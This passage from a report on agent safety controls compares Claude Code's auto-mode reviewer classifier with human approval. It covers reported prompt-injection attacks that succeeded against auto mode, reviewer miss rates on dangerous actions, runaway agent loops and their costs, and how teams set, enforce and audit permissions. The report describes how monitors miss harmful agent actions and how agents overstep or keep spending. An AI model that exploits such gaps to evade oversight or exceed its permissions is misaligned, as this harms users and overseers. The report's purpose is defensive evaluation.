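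Attacks could still succeed despite the zero. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, and zero successes across 72 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the independent researcher Rehberger later reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in 10 of 15 runs across three configurations. The samples are small and he designed the attacks to work, so they do not estimate an ordinary rate either, but they do show that a determined attacker can do better than the commissioned test suggests.

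Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through in the trial and wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. In response, he looked for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### How reviewers do on harder cases

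The trial used clearly dangerous commands inserted into a session. An agent's real mistakes can be harder to recognise because they arise from the task and look like reasonable next steps.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, which made the goal clear but left the target, the extent of the change or the risk uncertain. Their 128 prompts led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones, partly because many were file edits that the classifier never reviewed. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues present their result as reflecting a different workload, not as contradicting Anthropic's figures.

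| Test of a reviewer model | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: real overreaching actions | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary staff calls |
| Anthropic, March: synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% of ordinary staff calls |
| Anthropic, August: trial with testers | 11% | No figure |
| Anthropic, August: Apollo's attacks, after changes | 7% | No figure |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
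| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |

A reviewer's miss rate therefore depends heavily on the cases it receives. Nobody has measured how well people would do on Ji and colleagues' cases. People might do better, because a user knows which files or servers they meant, or they might approve almost everything, as the testers did.

What the reviewer can see may matter as much as whether it is a person or a model. In one of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks, a harmless-looking command runs a program that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request and command but runs a harmless program. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That fell to 6.9% when the researchers kept the same agent and reviewing model but replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, which gives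 the reviewer a report of what the command did.

Stricter judgement could not replace this evidence. Without a report of the effects, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% with one. The benchmark favours Caper because its designers built it around harm that the command does not reveal. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI classifier model, so the results do not measure the product that Anthropic ships.

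People have the same difficulty. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players most often missed a command that ran a project script under a familiar name. Of those who received it, 64.7% approved it, although a log above the prompt showed the script's suspicious contents.

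### Whether people would do better on their own systems

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the trial with testers. The game provides the closest independent data, with 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. Players missed about one threat in three, compared with 86% for the testers. But the players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Their vigilance also led to false alarms. For example, 45% blocked a routine command that clears old build files. According to scalex.dev, only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one safe command in five.

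The two results are not directly comparable because the commands and participants differed. But they suggest that when danger is rare and nobody has warned them, people miss many dangerous commands that they could recognise. If so, the testers did poorly at least partly because of inattention, which better incentives might reduce.

The testers had little reason to care what happened to the code. A developer who could lose a week's work or a customer's data might read more closely, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, gives some reason to doubt this. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often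 than the others for six of seven types of action.

These are the developers' own reports, and approving a request without close review doesn't necessarily mean missing a danger. Someone who knows a project well may have good reason to approve its usual test command quickly. But one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to often approving requests without much thought because of pressure to deliver.

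Evidence from code review suggests that habits also form over longer periods than one session. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers went from least to most experienced, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

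This fits habituation, but reviewers might also have learned to give agents more suitable tasks and so had less to object to. The typical size of the changes stayed the same, but their quality may have changed. Reviewing finished code also differs from approving a command mid-task.

Paying attention may not be enough to catch an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work could contain silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied widely. Even a developer with a strong interest in the result could miss a defect this way.

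### Rarer and better-informed prompts

Anthropic's trial tested human approval in its most tiring form, with many prompts, mostly for routine commands. Many users received prompts like these, so the trial is relevant to the choice of a default. Wang and colleagues found that the prompts in most products show a raw command on a single line. But defenders of human approval now mostly favour fewer prompts at more important points, and the trial provides little evidence about that approach. In March, Anthropic itself described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

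*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models why prompting people less often could catch more dangerous actions. In the model, an automatic guard misses some dangerous actions and passes others to a person, who becomes less likely to catch each one as the number of prompts grows. Past some point, the loss of attention from an extra prompt outweighs the added coverage. As a rough example using the trial's figures, if prompts covered every dangerous action but people were as inattentive as the testers were after 50 prompts, they would catch 5% of those actions. If prompts covered only 60% but people stayed as alert as the testers were early on, they would catch 60% of 17%, or about 10%.

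Ten per cent is still very poor, so rare prompts would have to make people much more attentive than the testers were at the start of a session. They might, since someone who sees one prompt a week would recognise it as unusual and have time to examine it.

The harness would still need to choose the right moments to ask for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared policies for when to ask, using simulated approvers who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Fewer prompts helped only if the important ones remained, and the ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. Neither of these studies measured people, so the benefit of rare prompts remains a plausible prediction.

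### A trial on real projects

A better test would recruit engineers to work on their own projects for several months and randomly assign them to one of four arrangements. The first would prompt the engineer for every action that needs approval, the second would use only a reviewer model, the third would prompt only for high-stakes actions and report their effects, and the fourth would combine a reviewer model with the prompts from the third. An independent group would choose the dangerous actions from real incidents and pair each with a harmless action that looks similar, to measure false alarms as well as misses. The harness would intercept the dangerous actions before they ran.

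Each engineer should face only one dangerous action, because a second would no longer come as a surprise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 80% and 89%, the trial would need about 250 engineers in each group, or about 1,000 people in total. That is slightly fewer than Anthropic hired.

The researchers should also record harm across all sessions, not only flagged ones, and have it graded by people who do not know which arrangement each engineer used. Even then, the engineers would have to agree beforehand to receive a false prompt at some unknown time, which could make them more careful than usual.

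## Do step limits and spending caps stop runaway loops?

Step limits and spending caps can stop a runaway loop without anyone judging whether each call is reasonable, but only if they count the calls that repeat. A reviewer that judges actions one at a time can approve every pass through the loop, because each call may look reasonable by itself.

### How a loop escapes its limit

Most agent frameworks offer a step limit. But developers may leave it out, misuse it, set it to an ineffective value or put it where it does not cover the repeated steps, according to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

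A limit is easiest to leave out where runs are unlimited by default, as in Anthropic's kit. A limit can also be too high to help, for example if a developer has raised it to 1,000 without first checking for a loop.

Retries can reset an agent's step count. Suppose an agent may take 25 steps, and a second program restarts it whenever it fails. Each restart begins a new count, so the loop can continue indefinitely without the agent ever exceeding its limit. Hou and colleagues describe a similar problem in which an evaluator keeps sending work back to an agent. The agent's turn limit doesn't restrict how many times the evaluator can reject its work.

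### A loop that only the model can end

Hou and colleagues' main example comes from a project called Bisheng. Its code includes a wrapper, a component that the agent framework calls when it needs a response from a model. For models from the Chinese company Moonshot, the wrapper contains its own loop:

1. The wrapper sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads the "finish reason", a label that gives the reason the response ended. The label "tool_calls" means that the model has requested a tool.
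3. If the model has requested a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. If the label is still "tool_calls", the wrapper returns to the first step with the longer conversation.

The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. The code has no maximum number of calls and no timeout. Its "break" command ends only the processing of tool requests within one response, and the outer loop continues.

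A step limit in the surrounding framework would not help much, because the framework calls the wrapper once, waits, and would count the whole repetition as one step. A spending cap that the harness checks between steps would have the same problem, but a cap at the model's provider could stop the calls.

Code like this can work well for a long time. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of ending the loop on each pass, independently of earlier passes. The chance that the loop runs more than 25 times is then 0.5²⁵, or about one in 33 million. If the search service breaks and the model's chance of stopping falls to 1% per pass, the chance of more than 25 passes rises to 0.99²⁵, or 78%. A developer who tests only with working tools would probably miss the problem.

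Two other projects in the study have loops that repeat until the model produces usable output. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and tries again if the program cannot read the plan or rejects it. When the model returns an empty answer, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds a request for "a real output" and calls the model again. Neither loop limits the number of attempts, so a model that keeps making the same mistake can keep the program running.

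### What a scan of 6,549 projects found

Hou and colleagues looked for such loops with static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. They collected 6,549 public Python projects that used at least one of eight agent frameworks. Their tool, IAL-Scan, maps how model calls, tools and agents can lead back to one another. It reports a loop if no effective limit covers it and it can repeatedly make costly calls or add to stored data such as the conversation.

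The first stage found 340 possible cases in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then discarded those that looked harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six loops had effective limits in places the tool could not interpret, such as a framework's default setting.

| Type of loop | Confirmed cases | What keeps it going |
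|---|---|---|
| Retry | 17 | An error or rejected answer leads to another attempt |
| Tool calls | 16 | The model keeps requesting tools |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | The agents keep replying to one another |
| Workflow | 9 | One operation leads back to an earlier one |
| Message re-entry | 7 | A new message starts the process again |
| Delegation or evaluation | 5 | One agent or evaluator keeps calling another |

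LangGraph and AutoGen accounted for 45 of the 68 cases. Both frameworks let developers create loops without writing an ordinary loop command. More of the projects may use these two frameworks, so the count does not show that they are riskier than the others.

"Confirmed" means that the researchers agreed, from reading the code, that the loop had no effective limit, not that it had ever run away. The study is therefore good evidence that developers leave such gaps, but little evidence of how often the gaps cause harm.

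The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but this is not the true rate of unlimited loops. The scan covers only loops visible in the code. It doesn't count agents that stay within their limits but make no progress, and it can miss limits or loops in unusual custom code. The sample excluded private company systems, other programming languages and other frameworks.

The researchers estimated what IAL-Scan had missed by comparing it with two simpler methods, OpenAI's Codex and direct questions to GPT-5.5 about individual files. These methods flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, of which seven were genuine cases. IAL-Scan had therefore found 68 of 75 known cases, or 91%. In two reruns, GPT-5.5 discarded more of the genuine cases, and the tool found only 64 and then 60 (85% and 80%).

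Even these figures are probably too high, because the researchers searched for missed cases only in the 264 projects where the first stage had already found something. If 1% of the other 6,285 projects contained an unlimited loop, there would be about 63 more affected projects, which would more than double the total.

### When every loop has a limit

A system can also make far too many calls even when every loop has a limit. Suppose a main agent has a limit of 25 steps and starts one subagent at each step. If each subagent also has a limit of 25 steps, and the harness allows up to three attempts at each subagent step, the subagents can make up to 25 × 25 × 3 = 1,875 model calls.

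| Arrangement | Most model calls at the lowest level |
|---|---|
| One agent with 25 steps | 25 |
| The same agent with 3 attempts per step | 75 |
| 25 subagents with 25 steps each | 625 |
| 25 subagents with 25 steps and 3 attempts per step | 1,875 |
| One further layer of subagents | 46,875 |

At the prices used earlier, a single 25-step run costs $1.95 without caching. If the provider charges for every attempt, the 25 subagents could cost about $146, or 75 times as much. Neither setting, 25 or 3, looks dangerous to a developer who checks each one separately.

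Using a single count for the whole run, as Microsoft recommends for spending, avoids this multiplication. With a shared limit of 200 model calls, the harness stops the run at 200 calls however the agents divide the work. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks provide default budgets and carry them through every tool call and handover between agents.

### Repetition in teams of agents

Repetition is common in multi-agent systems, but research doesn't show that it usually causes a runaway loop. Cemri and Pan (2025) developed MAST, a catalogue of multi-agent failures, and applied it to 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures, and agents not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%. These are shares of failures, not of runs. A model assigned most of the labels, and the agents used models from 2024 and 2025.

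*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the catalogue to newer models and again finds that step repetition is the most common failure, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But with Gemini, repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition is probably a normal part of investigating a problem, so a harness that stopped an agent at its first repeated step would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. The paper's overall rates of 15.7% and 12.4% are identical to those in MAST, so they are probably not independent confirmation.

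Agents that each keep their own context may need different measures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, does not arise between such agents. But two of them could still exchange new messages indefinitely. Each message might look like progress to the agent receiving it, and only a count of the whole exchange would show how long it had lasted.

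### The $47,000 loop and better-documented cases

In the most widely repeated story of a runaway loop, two of four agents researching market data reportedly asked each other for help and clarification for 11 days, and the bill reached $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces the story to GetOnStack, which was developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns that the account is promotional.

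The weekly costs in the story also don't add up to $47,000. They are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658. The story changed as it spread. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it from a Medium post to a Tech Startups article that gave each agent a role. *Runaway Tool Loops*, a page by PolicyLayer, which sells controls for agents, describes an "Analyzer" and a "Verifier" instead of two agents asking for clarification. PolicyLayer found no named corporate victim or conventional post-mortem, and marks the case as only partly verified. The loop is technically plausible, but the amount is poor evidence of what such failures cost.

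In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, gives a first-hand account of a smaller case. He left Codex working on a computer at home while he travelled in Europe, and it kept reviewing the same data. He had set no limit on automatic credit purchases, so OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. The charges totalled just under $500, and he received no refund. His explanation of the cause may be unreliable because it came partly from Codex, but the charges appeared on his bill.

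Automatic top-ups remove the protection of a prepaid balance. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had his account set to buy another $1,000 of tokens whenever the balance ran low. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports that a weekend of coding with Claude cost him $1,000. He blamed some of his spending on agents drifting from the task, so a loop was not necessarily the cause. Many of his staff needed approval to exceed their spending limits, but he had no such limit.

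The journalist Evan Ratliff created a group of agents to run a small company, and they kept discussing an outdoor trip after he logged off. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that they stopped only when they had used up his $30 of prepaid credit. Ratliff and his adviser then limited each agent's turns in meetings, but the agents often spent those turns complimenting one another. The turn limits shortened later conversations, but neither they nor the credit limit made the agents' work more useful.

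Costs can also rise too quickly for a person to notice. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a case from Mandiant, Google's security company, in which an accounting agent stuck in a loop made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to other software services) in under an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. Mandiant's client is unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the account. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the trigger was a corrupted empty value in a financial company's records, which a formatting tool failed to process.

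Each call cost about $3.30 on average, so a $100 cap would have stopped the agent after roughly 30 calls if the software recorded each charge before allowing the next. A daily billing alert would have come too late. The cap might also have reduced the disruption to transactions, but only if repeated actions caused the damage, since a single destructive action can happen within any step limit.

### Measuring the harm that quotas prevent

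Published incidents cannot show how much limits help, because people rarely report a loop that a limit stopped after two dollars. Measuring the benefit requires estimating what would have happened without the limit.

Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times with a $5 cap on each run, and 40 runs reach the cap. Ten are runaway loops, and the other 30 are legitimate tasks that each lose $20 of work when the harness stops them. If each loop would otherwise have cost $500 before somebody noticed it, the cap saves $4,950 and loses $600. If somebody would have noticed each loop at $20, the cap saves only $150, and the company would do better with a higher one. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how quickly people would notice a loop without the cap.

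Researchers could estimate these amounts by copying runs that reach a limit into a sandbox and letting them continue under a much higher limit. Graders would record which runs finished the task, which made no further progress and how much each one spent. *Agent in a Bottle* did something similar with its interrupted runs. A fuller study would need to use runs from ordinary work and also count repeated emails, payments and database changes, which the token bill leaves out.

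Researchers could also test limits on the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed. They could run each project in a sandbox, make its tools fail or return empty results, and count how often the loop repeats with and without a limit. They could then move the limit from an inner agent to the whole run and measure how many more loops it stops. The results would show which gaps lead to runaway loops under realistic faults, but not how common those faults are. To measure that, researchers would need providers' records of how many sessions reach a cap and how many of those finish after the customer raises it.

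## How teams choose, enforce and audit the limits

A step limit that suits one agent can cut off another in the middle of ordinary work, so each team has to find the right limits for its own agent. Suppose an online shop receives 2,000 support requests a week, 600 of which end in a refund, and wants an agent to answer customers and issue refunds.

### From a list of actions to permissions

The team first lists what the agent could do, whether the shop could reverse each action, and what a single mistake could cost. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes reversibility, access to sensitive data and the range of possible actions among the factors that determine how much harm an error can do.

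| Action | Can the shop reverse it? | Cost of one mistake | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to reverse | Exposure of another customer's data | Allow, for the customer who wrote in |
| Change a delivery address | Until the parcel ships | A lost parcel | Allow |
| Reply to the customer | No | A promise the shop has to keep | Allow |
| Refund up to $50 | Rarely | $50 | Allow |
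| Refund over $50, up to $500 | Rarely | $500 | Ask a person |
| Refund over $500 | Rarely | Thousands of dollars | Deny |
| Delete an account | No | Loss of a customer's records | No tool |

IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, including payments, but it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The shop sets that amount at $50. Of its 600 weekly refunds, 450 are for $50 or less, 135 are for up to $500, and 15 are larger. If staff had to approve every refund, they would receive 120 prompts per working day. With the threshold, they receive 27 and have more time to read each one. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the staff are then approvers.

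The refund tool enforces these amounts, whatever the model outputs. The limits apply to the total refunded on an order, because the agent could otherwise split a $400 refund into eight payments of $50. The tool also caps unapproved refunds at $2,500 a day. These refunds average $22 each and total about $1,400 on an average day. They reached $2,100 on the busiest day of the past year.

IMDA's case studies describe real companies with similar arrangements. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For the next 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving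 $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study does not give the agent's error rate.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, gives its payroll agent a new authorisation each month. Each authorisation covers one payroll run up to a fixed total, so someone has to renew the agent's authority deliberately. The shop's $2,500 cap has no expiry and could stay in place long after it stopped making sense.

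### Step and spending limits from measured runs

To set the remaining limits, the team needs to know how many steps a normal request takes. It runs the agent on 1,000 past requests in a copy of its systems where refunds move no money, with a ceiling of 100 steps in case the agent gets stuck in a loop. The median run takes 6 steps, the 95th percentile is 14 and the 99th is 22.

Anthropic advises starting token budgets at the 99th percentile and then testing higher and lower values. This also works for step limits. Ten of the shop's runs took more than 22 steps. Seven of them were legitimate requests about several parcels, and the longest of these runs took 31 steps. In the other three, the agent kept repeating an order lookup that returned nothing. Two of these loops ended after 44 and 61 steps, and the third ended at the 100-step ceiling.

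The table compares four possible limits. The costs assume 1,000 new tokens per step, $3 per million input tokens and no caching.

| Step limit | Legitimate runs stopped, of 1,000 | Loops stopped, of 3 | Legitimate requests stopped per week | Input cost of a run that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 47 | 3 | 94 | $0.32 |
| 22 | 7 | 3 | 14 | $0.76 |
| 35 | 0 | 3 | 0 | $1.89 |
| 60 | 0 | 2 | 0 | $5.49 |

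The team chooses a limit of 35. A limit of 22 would save about $1 per loop, but it would stop no more loops and would interrupt about 14 legitimate requests a week. No request was wrongly stopped at 35 in 1,000 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about six requests a week.

Small samples make estimates of the 99th percentile unreliable. With 1,000 runs, the true value could plausibly lie between the 4th and the 17th longest run. With 100 runs, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the longest one or two.

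The team sets the spending cap at $2 per run, just above the cost of 35 steps. If all 2,000 weekly runs reached that cap, they would cost $4,000, so the team adds a weekly cap of $500. The normal weekly bill is about $200, and an alert at $350 gives staff time to investigate before the cap stops the agent for every customer.

The team also considers an advisory task budget. Anthropic tells developers to choose one by adding up the output tokens from every request in a run and the tokens in the tool results. The shop's median run uses about 6,000 tokens by this count, but Anthropic accepts no budget below 20,000. A task budget could therefore help pace only the longest runs, so the team decides against it.

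### What happens when the agent reaches a limit

Before launch, the team deliberately triggers each limit. IMDA similarly recommends attempting forbidden actions to check that the restrictions work.

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a $600 refund | The tool rejects it and a person receives the request |
| The steps run out after a refund but before the reply | A person receives a note of the refund, and a second attempt does not pay again |
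| Ten $50 refunds arrive at once with $100 left for the day | Exactly two succeed |
| The approval system is offline | The refund does not go through |
| Every order lookup returns nothing | The run ends by step 35 |

The test with ten simultaneous refunds is easy to overlook. If all ten runs read the day's total before any of them updates it, each finds the same $100 available and the shop pays out $500. To prevent this, the tool has to reserve the money before making each payment.

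For the first two weeks, staff must approve every refund. They reject 3 of the 900 small ones. At that rate, approval prevents 1.5 wrong refunds a week, worth about $33 in total, and takes 7.5 hours a week at one minute per refund. Even if the true error rate is three times as high, the review costs more than it saves, so the team lets the agent issue small refunds alone.

Staff also overturn 8 of the 270 refunds between $50 and $500. The overturned refunds average $180, so requiring approval saves about $720 a week. Each review takes two minutes, for a total of 4.5 hours a week, and the team keeps the approval requirement. Both calculations assume that staff notice the errors, which the team has to check in the later audit.

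### Who may change which setting

At the shop, anyone on duty can stop the agent or lower a limit. Only the finance manager can raise a refund limit, and developers must repeat the tests before they raise the step limit. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A support worker who may refund up to $200 therefore can't approve the agent's request to refund $400.

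The shop's developers use coding agents to maintain its software, and the same setting can appear in several places. In Claude Code, an organisation's managed settings take precedence, followed by command-line settings, the user's own file for the project, the project's shared file and the user's general file. According to Anthropic, a developer can therefore override a team's shared setting but not one the organisation manages.

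As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes Codex "requirements", which users cannot override, and "managed defaults", which users can change during a session but which are restored the next time Codex starts. The table compares these rules with those in Anthropic's *Managed settings*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Several policies from the organisation | Uses the highest-ranked one and mostly ignores the others, unless an administrator chooses to combine them | Combines them, and the higher-ranked one prevails on each setting |
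| Exceptions | Different policies for different groups | Different policies for groups, and different sandbox rules for particular machines |
| Organisation's command rules | Allow, ask or deny | Ask or deny only |
| Unreadable policy | Usually refuses to start if a policy file on the machine is malformed | Starts without the cloud policy if it cannot fetch it and has no valid saved copy |

Both companies also guard against settings that arrive with downloaded code. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* explains that Codex loads a project's settings only if the user trusts the project. Claude Code similarly delays a project's allow rules.

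Mistakes with these rules can leave an agent less restricted than administrators intended. Claude Code combines permission rules from different files, so developers can add their own allow rules to the organisation's. An administrator can prevent this by setting Claude Code to apply only managed permission rules, but it then also ignores the deny and ask rules in users' and projects' files. This removes protections unless the administrator first copies the important rules into the managed settings.

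When a Codex user belongs to several groups, Codex applies only the first matching group policy. If that policy restricts only the sandbox and a later one restricts only approvals, Codex ignores the restriction on approvals. Adding someone to another group could therefore remove a restriction.

Anthropic is more cautious when Claude Code can't read a managed list of deny or ask rules. Claude Code then doesn't apply the allow rules from the same policy either, so permissions never take effect without their accompanying restrictions. However, if the operating system denies access to the whole policy file and the organisation has supplied no other policy, Claude Code starts without one. Administrators should therefore use the command Anthropic provides to check what each machine has loaded. Developers with administrator rights on their own machines can also edit the policy file, and neither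 company's policy controls other tools.

### How permissions drift

Permissions tend to widen over time because users can grant them quickly and may never reconsider them. If a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule. In a version-controlled project, the rule generally covers the whole repository, even if the user was working in one subfolder. According to IMDA, approval to edit files in Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lasts for only one session, but approval for a shell command can be permanent.

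Anthropic has published the best figures on drift. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit almost as much. It does not specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all users, about 97% of rule-writers had a rule this broad. If they are percentages of rule-writers, 48% of rule-writers did, or about 24% of all users.

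Anthropic published these figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default, and they support that decision because auto mode ignores such broad rules. The figures count only existing rules, not how often agents relied on them or whether harm followed. Still, even the lower reading means about one user in four had effectively switched off approval for shell commands.

Auto mode leaves these rules in the settings file, and they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. A developer might leave auto mode to check changes to a live system by hand, as the engineer at Gusto does. If the developer had earlier allowed every Python command, those commands would then run without a prompt or a reviewer model. Deleting the rule is safer than relying on auto mode to ignore it.

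Auditors who check only allow rules would also miss the quarter of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, where Anthropic says allow rules have no effect. The logs therefore need to record each session's mode. Administrators can also turn off bypass mode for everyone.

### The quarterly audit

In the 13 weeks after staff stop approving small refunds, the shop's agent handles 26,000 requests. The auditors compare its logs with its permissions.

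| Record | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds without approval | 5,850; 2 errors in a random sample of 300 | Keep the $50 threshold |
| Requests for approval | 1,755; staff refused 35, with a median response time of 4 seconds | Examine 200 approved refunds again |
| Calls that the refund tool rejected | 210, of which 180 included a delivery charge by mistake | Correct the tool's description |
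| Runs that reached 35 steps | 78, of which 74 were loops | Repair the order lookup |
| Address changes | None, because customers use the website | Remove the tool |

The unused address tool shows how the permissions an agent has been granted can differ from those it uses. Removing the tool takes away nothing the agent uses and eliminates one way for it to do harm. Teams need some judgement when comparing granted and used permissions, because a tool for rare emergencies may also go unused for a quarter. For coding agents, OpenAI recommends regularly comparing users' local settings with the organisation's policy to detect drift.

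IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or very short response times may indicate that reviewers are approving actions without reading them. But staff also refuse few requests when the agent is usually right, so the shop needs another check. A second person examines 200 approved refunds without time pressure and finds that 10 should have been refused. If that 5% holds for all 1,720 approvals, staff approved about 86 wrong refunds and caught only 35 of about 121, or about 29%.

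The earlier estimate of what approval saves therefore included only some of the errors. The team rewrites the prompt to show the order history and the reason for the refund, and requires a written justification for refunds above $200. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests written justifications for high-risk actions.

Vorwerck reports that auto mode denied an action in about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May 2026, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer model is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure shows that the reviewer intervenes, but Gusto would have to check a sample of denials to learn how many were correct, and a sample of allowed actions to find what the reviewer missed.

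### Scores for autonomy and risk

A company with hundreds of agents cannot examine each one this closely. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring agents from their code, without running them. Reviewers give a low, middle or high score for each of five attributes: the actions the agent can take, its environment, how its interactions are organised, how it involves people, and how well people can monitor it. For example, an agent's score for actions is low if it can only converse, middle if it has specific tools, and high if it can run any code.

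Three researchers scored ten applications built with the AutoGen framework. They gave eight a high score for actions and seven a high score for human involvement, which means that the agents never consult the user. The researchers' agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest, at 0.30, for actions, the attribute that matters most for an agent with access to money. This was partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks.

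These scores also leave out the values of many limits. If the shop raised its limit on unapproved refunds from $50 to $5,000 in the payment system, the agent's score would stay the same because its own code would not change. Like the scan for unlimited loops, code inspection can help auditors decide which agents to examine, but it does not replace tests of the running system.

Risk tiers serve a similar purpose. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and authority to act. A single 3 or full autonomy puts the agent in the highest tier. ARC also averages the scores, but the average makes no difference under its stated rules, because it can't reach the 1.5 threshold unless at least one dimension already scores 2 or more.

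This prevents a serious danger from being hidden by an average, but it makes the tiers coarse. The shop's agent would probably score 3 because it can make payments that are hard to reverse, and it would stay in the highest tier whether its limit was $50 or $50,000. A tier can help a company decide how thoroughly to review an agent, as the drug company MSD does with five levels of agency, according to IMDA. Dayos's approach is more useful for setting permissions because it ranks types of request, so the same agent can have different limits for different work.

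### Repeating the tests when the model changes

Liu, Saxena and Asthana recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment change. A change of model should count, even if nobody edits the agent's settings. For example, a team that has never set the effort level may move from high effort to medium when it switches to Claude Opus 5.5, because the models' defaults differ.

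Suppose the shop makes this switch and repeats its 1,000 test requests. The median falls from 6 steps to 5, but the agent now issues 12 of 300 refunds without checking that the customer has returned the item, up from 3. The team could set effort to high, but it would be better to make the refund tool reject any payment without a confirmed return, because that protection doesn't depend on the model.

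Software updates can also change what a setting does. Before version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, one invalid value in an organisation's sandbox settings could make the program ignore almost all of them. Newer versions handle each setting separately and usually treat an invalid on-or-off value as the stricter option. Two machines running different versions could therefore enforce different limits from the same policy file.

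Each test report should record the model and harness versions, the effort level, the permission rules and, where the provider still offers it, the temperature. Without this record, a team that notices a change in behaviour cannot tell what caused it.

### What guidance and law ask for

IMDA's framework offers guidance on agent limits. It recommends that organisations give agents only the tools and data they need, prefer enforced restrictions to instructions in a prompt, and have a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It also recommends giving each agent a unique identity linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, so that logged actions can be traced to whoever is accountable for them. The organisation decides how much remaining risk to accept.

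Liu, Saxena and Asthana describe as influential but largely voluntary the guidance from two American bodies, the standards agency NIST and the software-security foundation OWASP. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets out four general functions: govern, map, measure and manage. OWASP's work is more specific to agents and includes a list of the ten main security risks for agentic applications in 2026. A team could use NIST's framework to organise its reviews and OWASP's list to choose what to test, but it would still need its own data to set a step limit.

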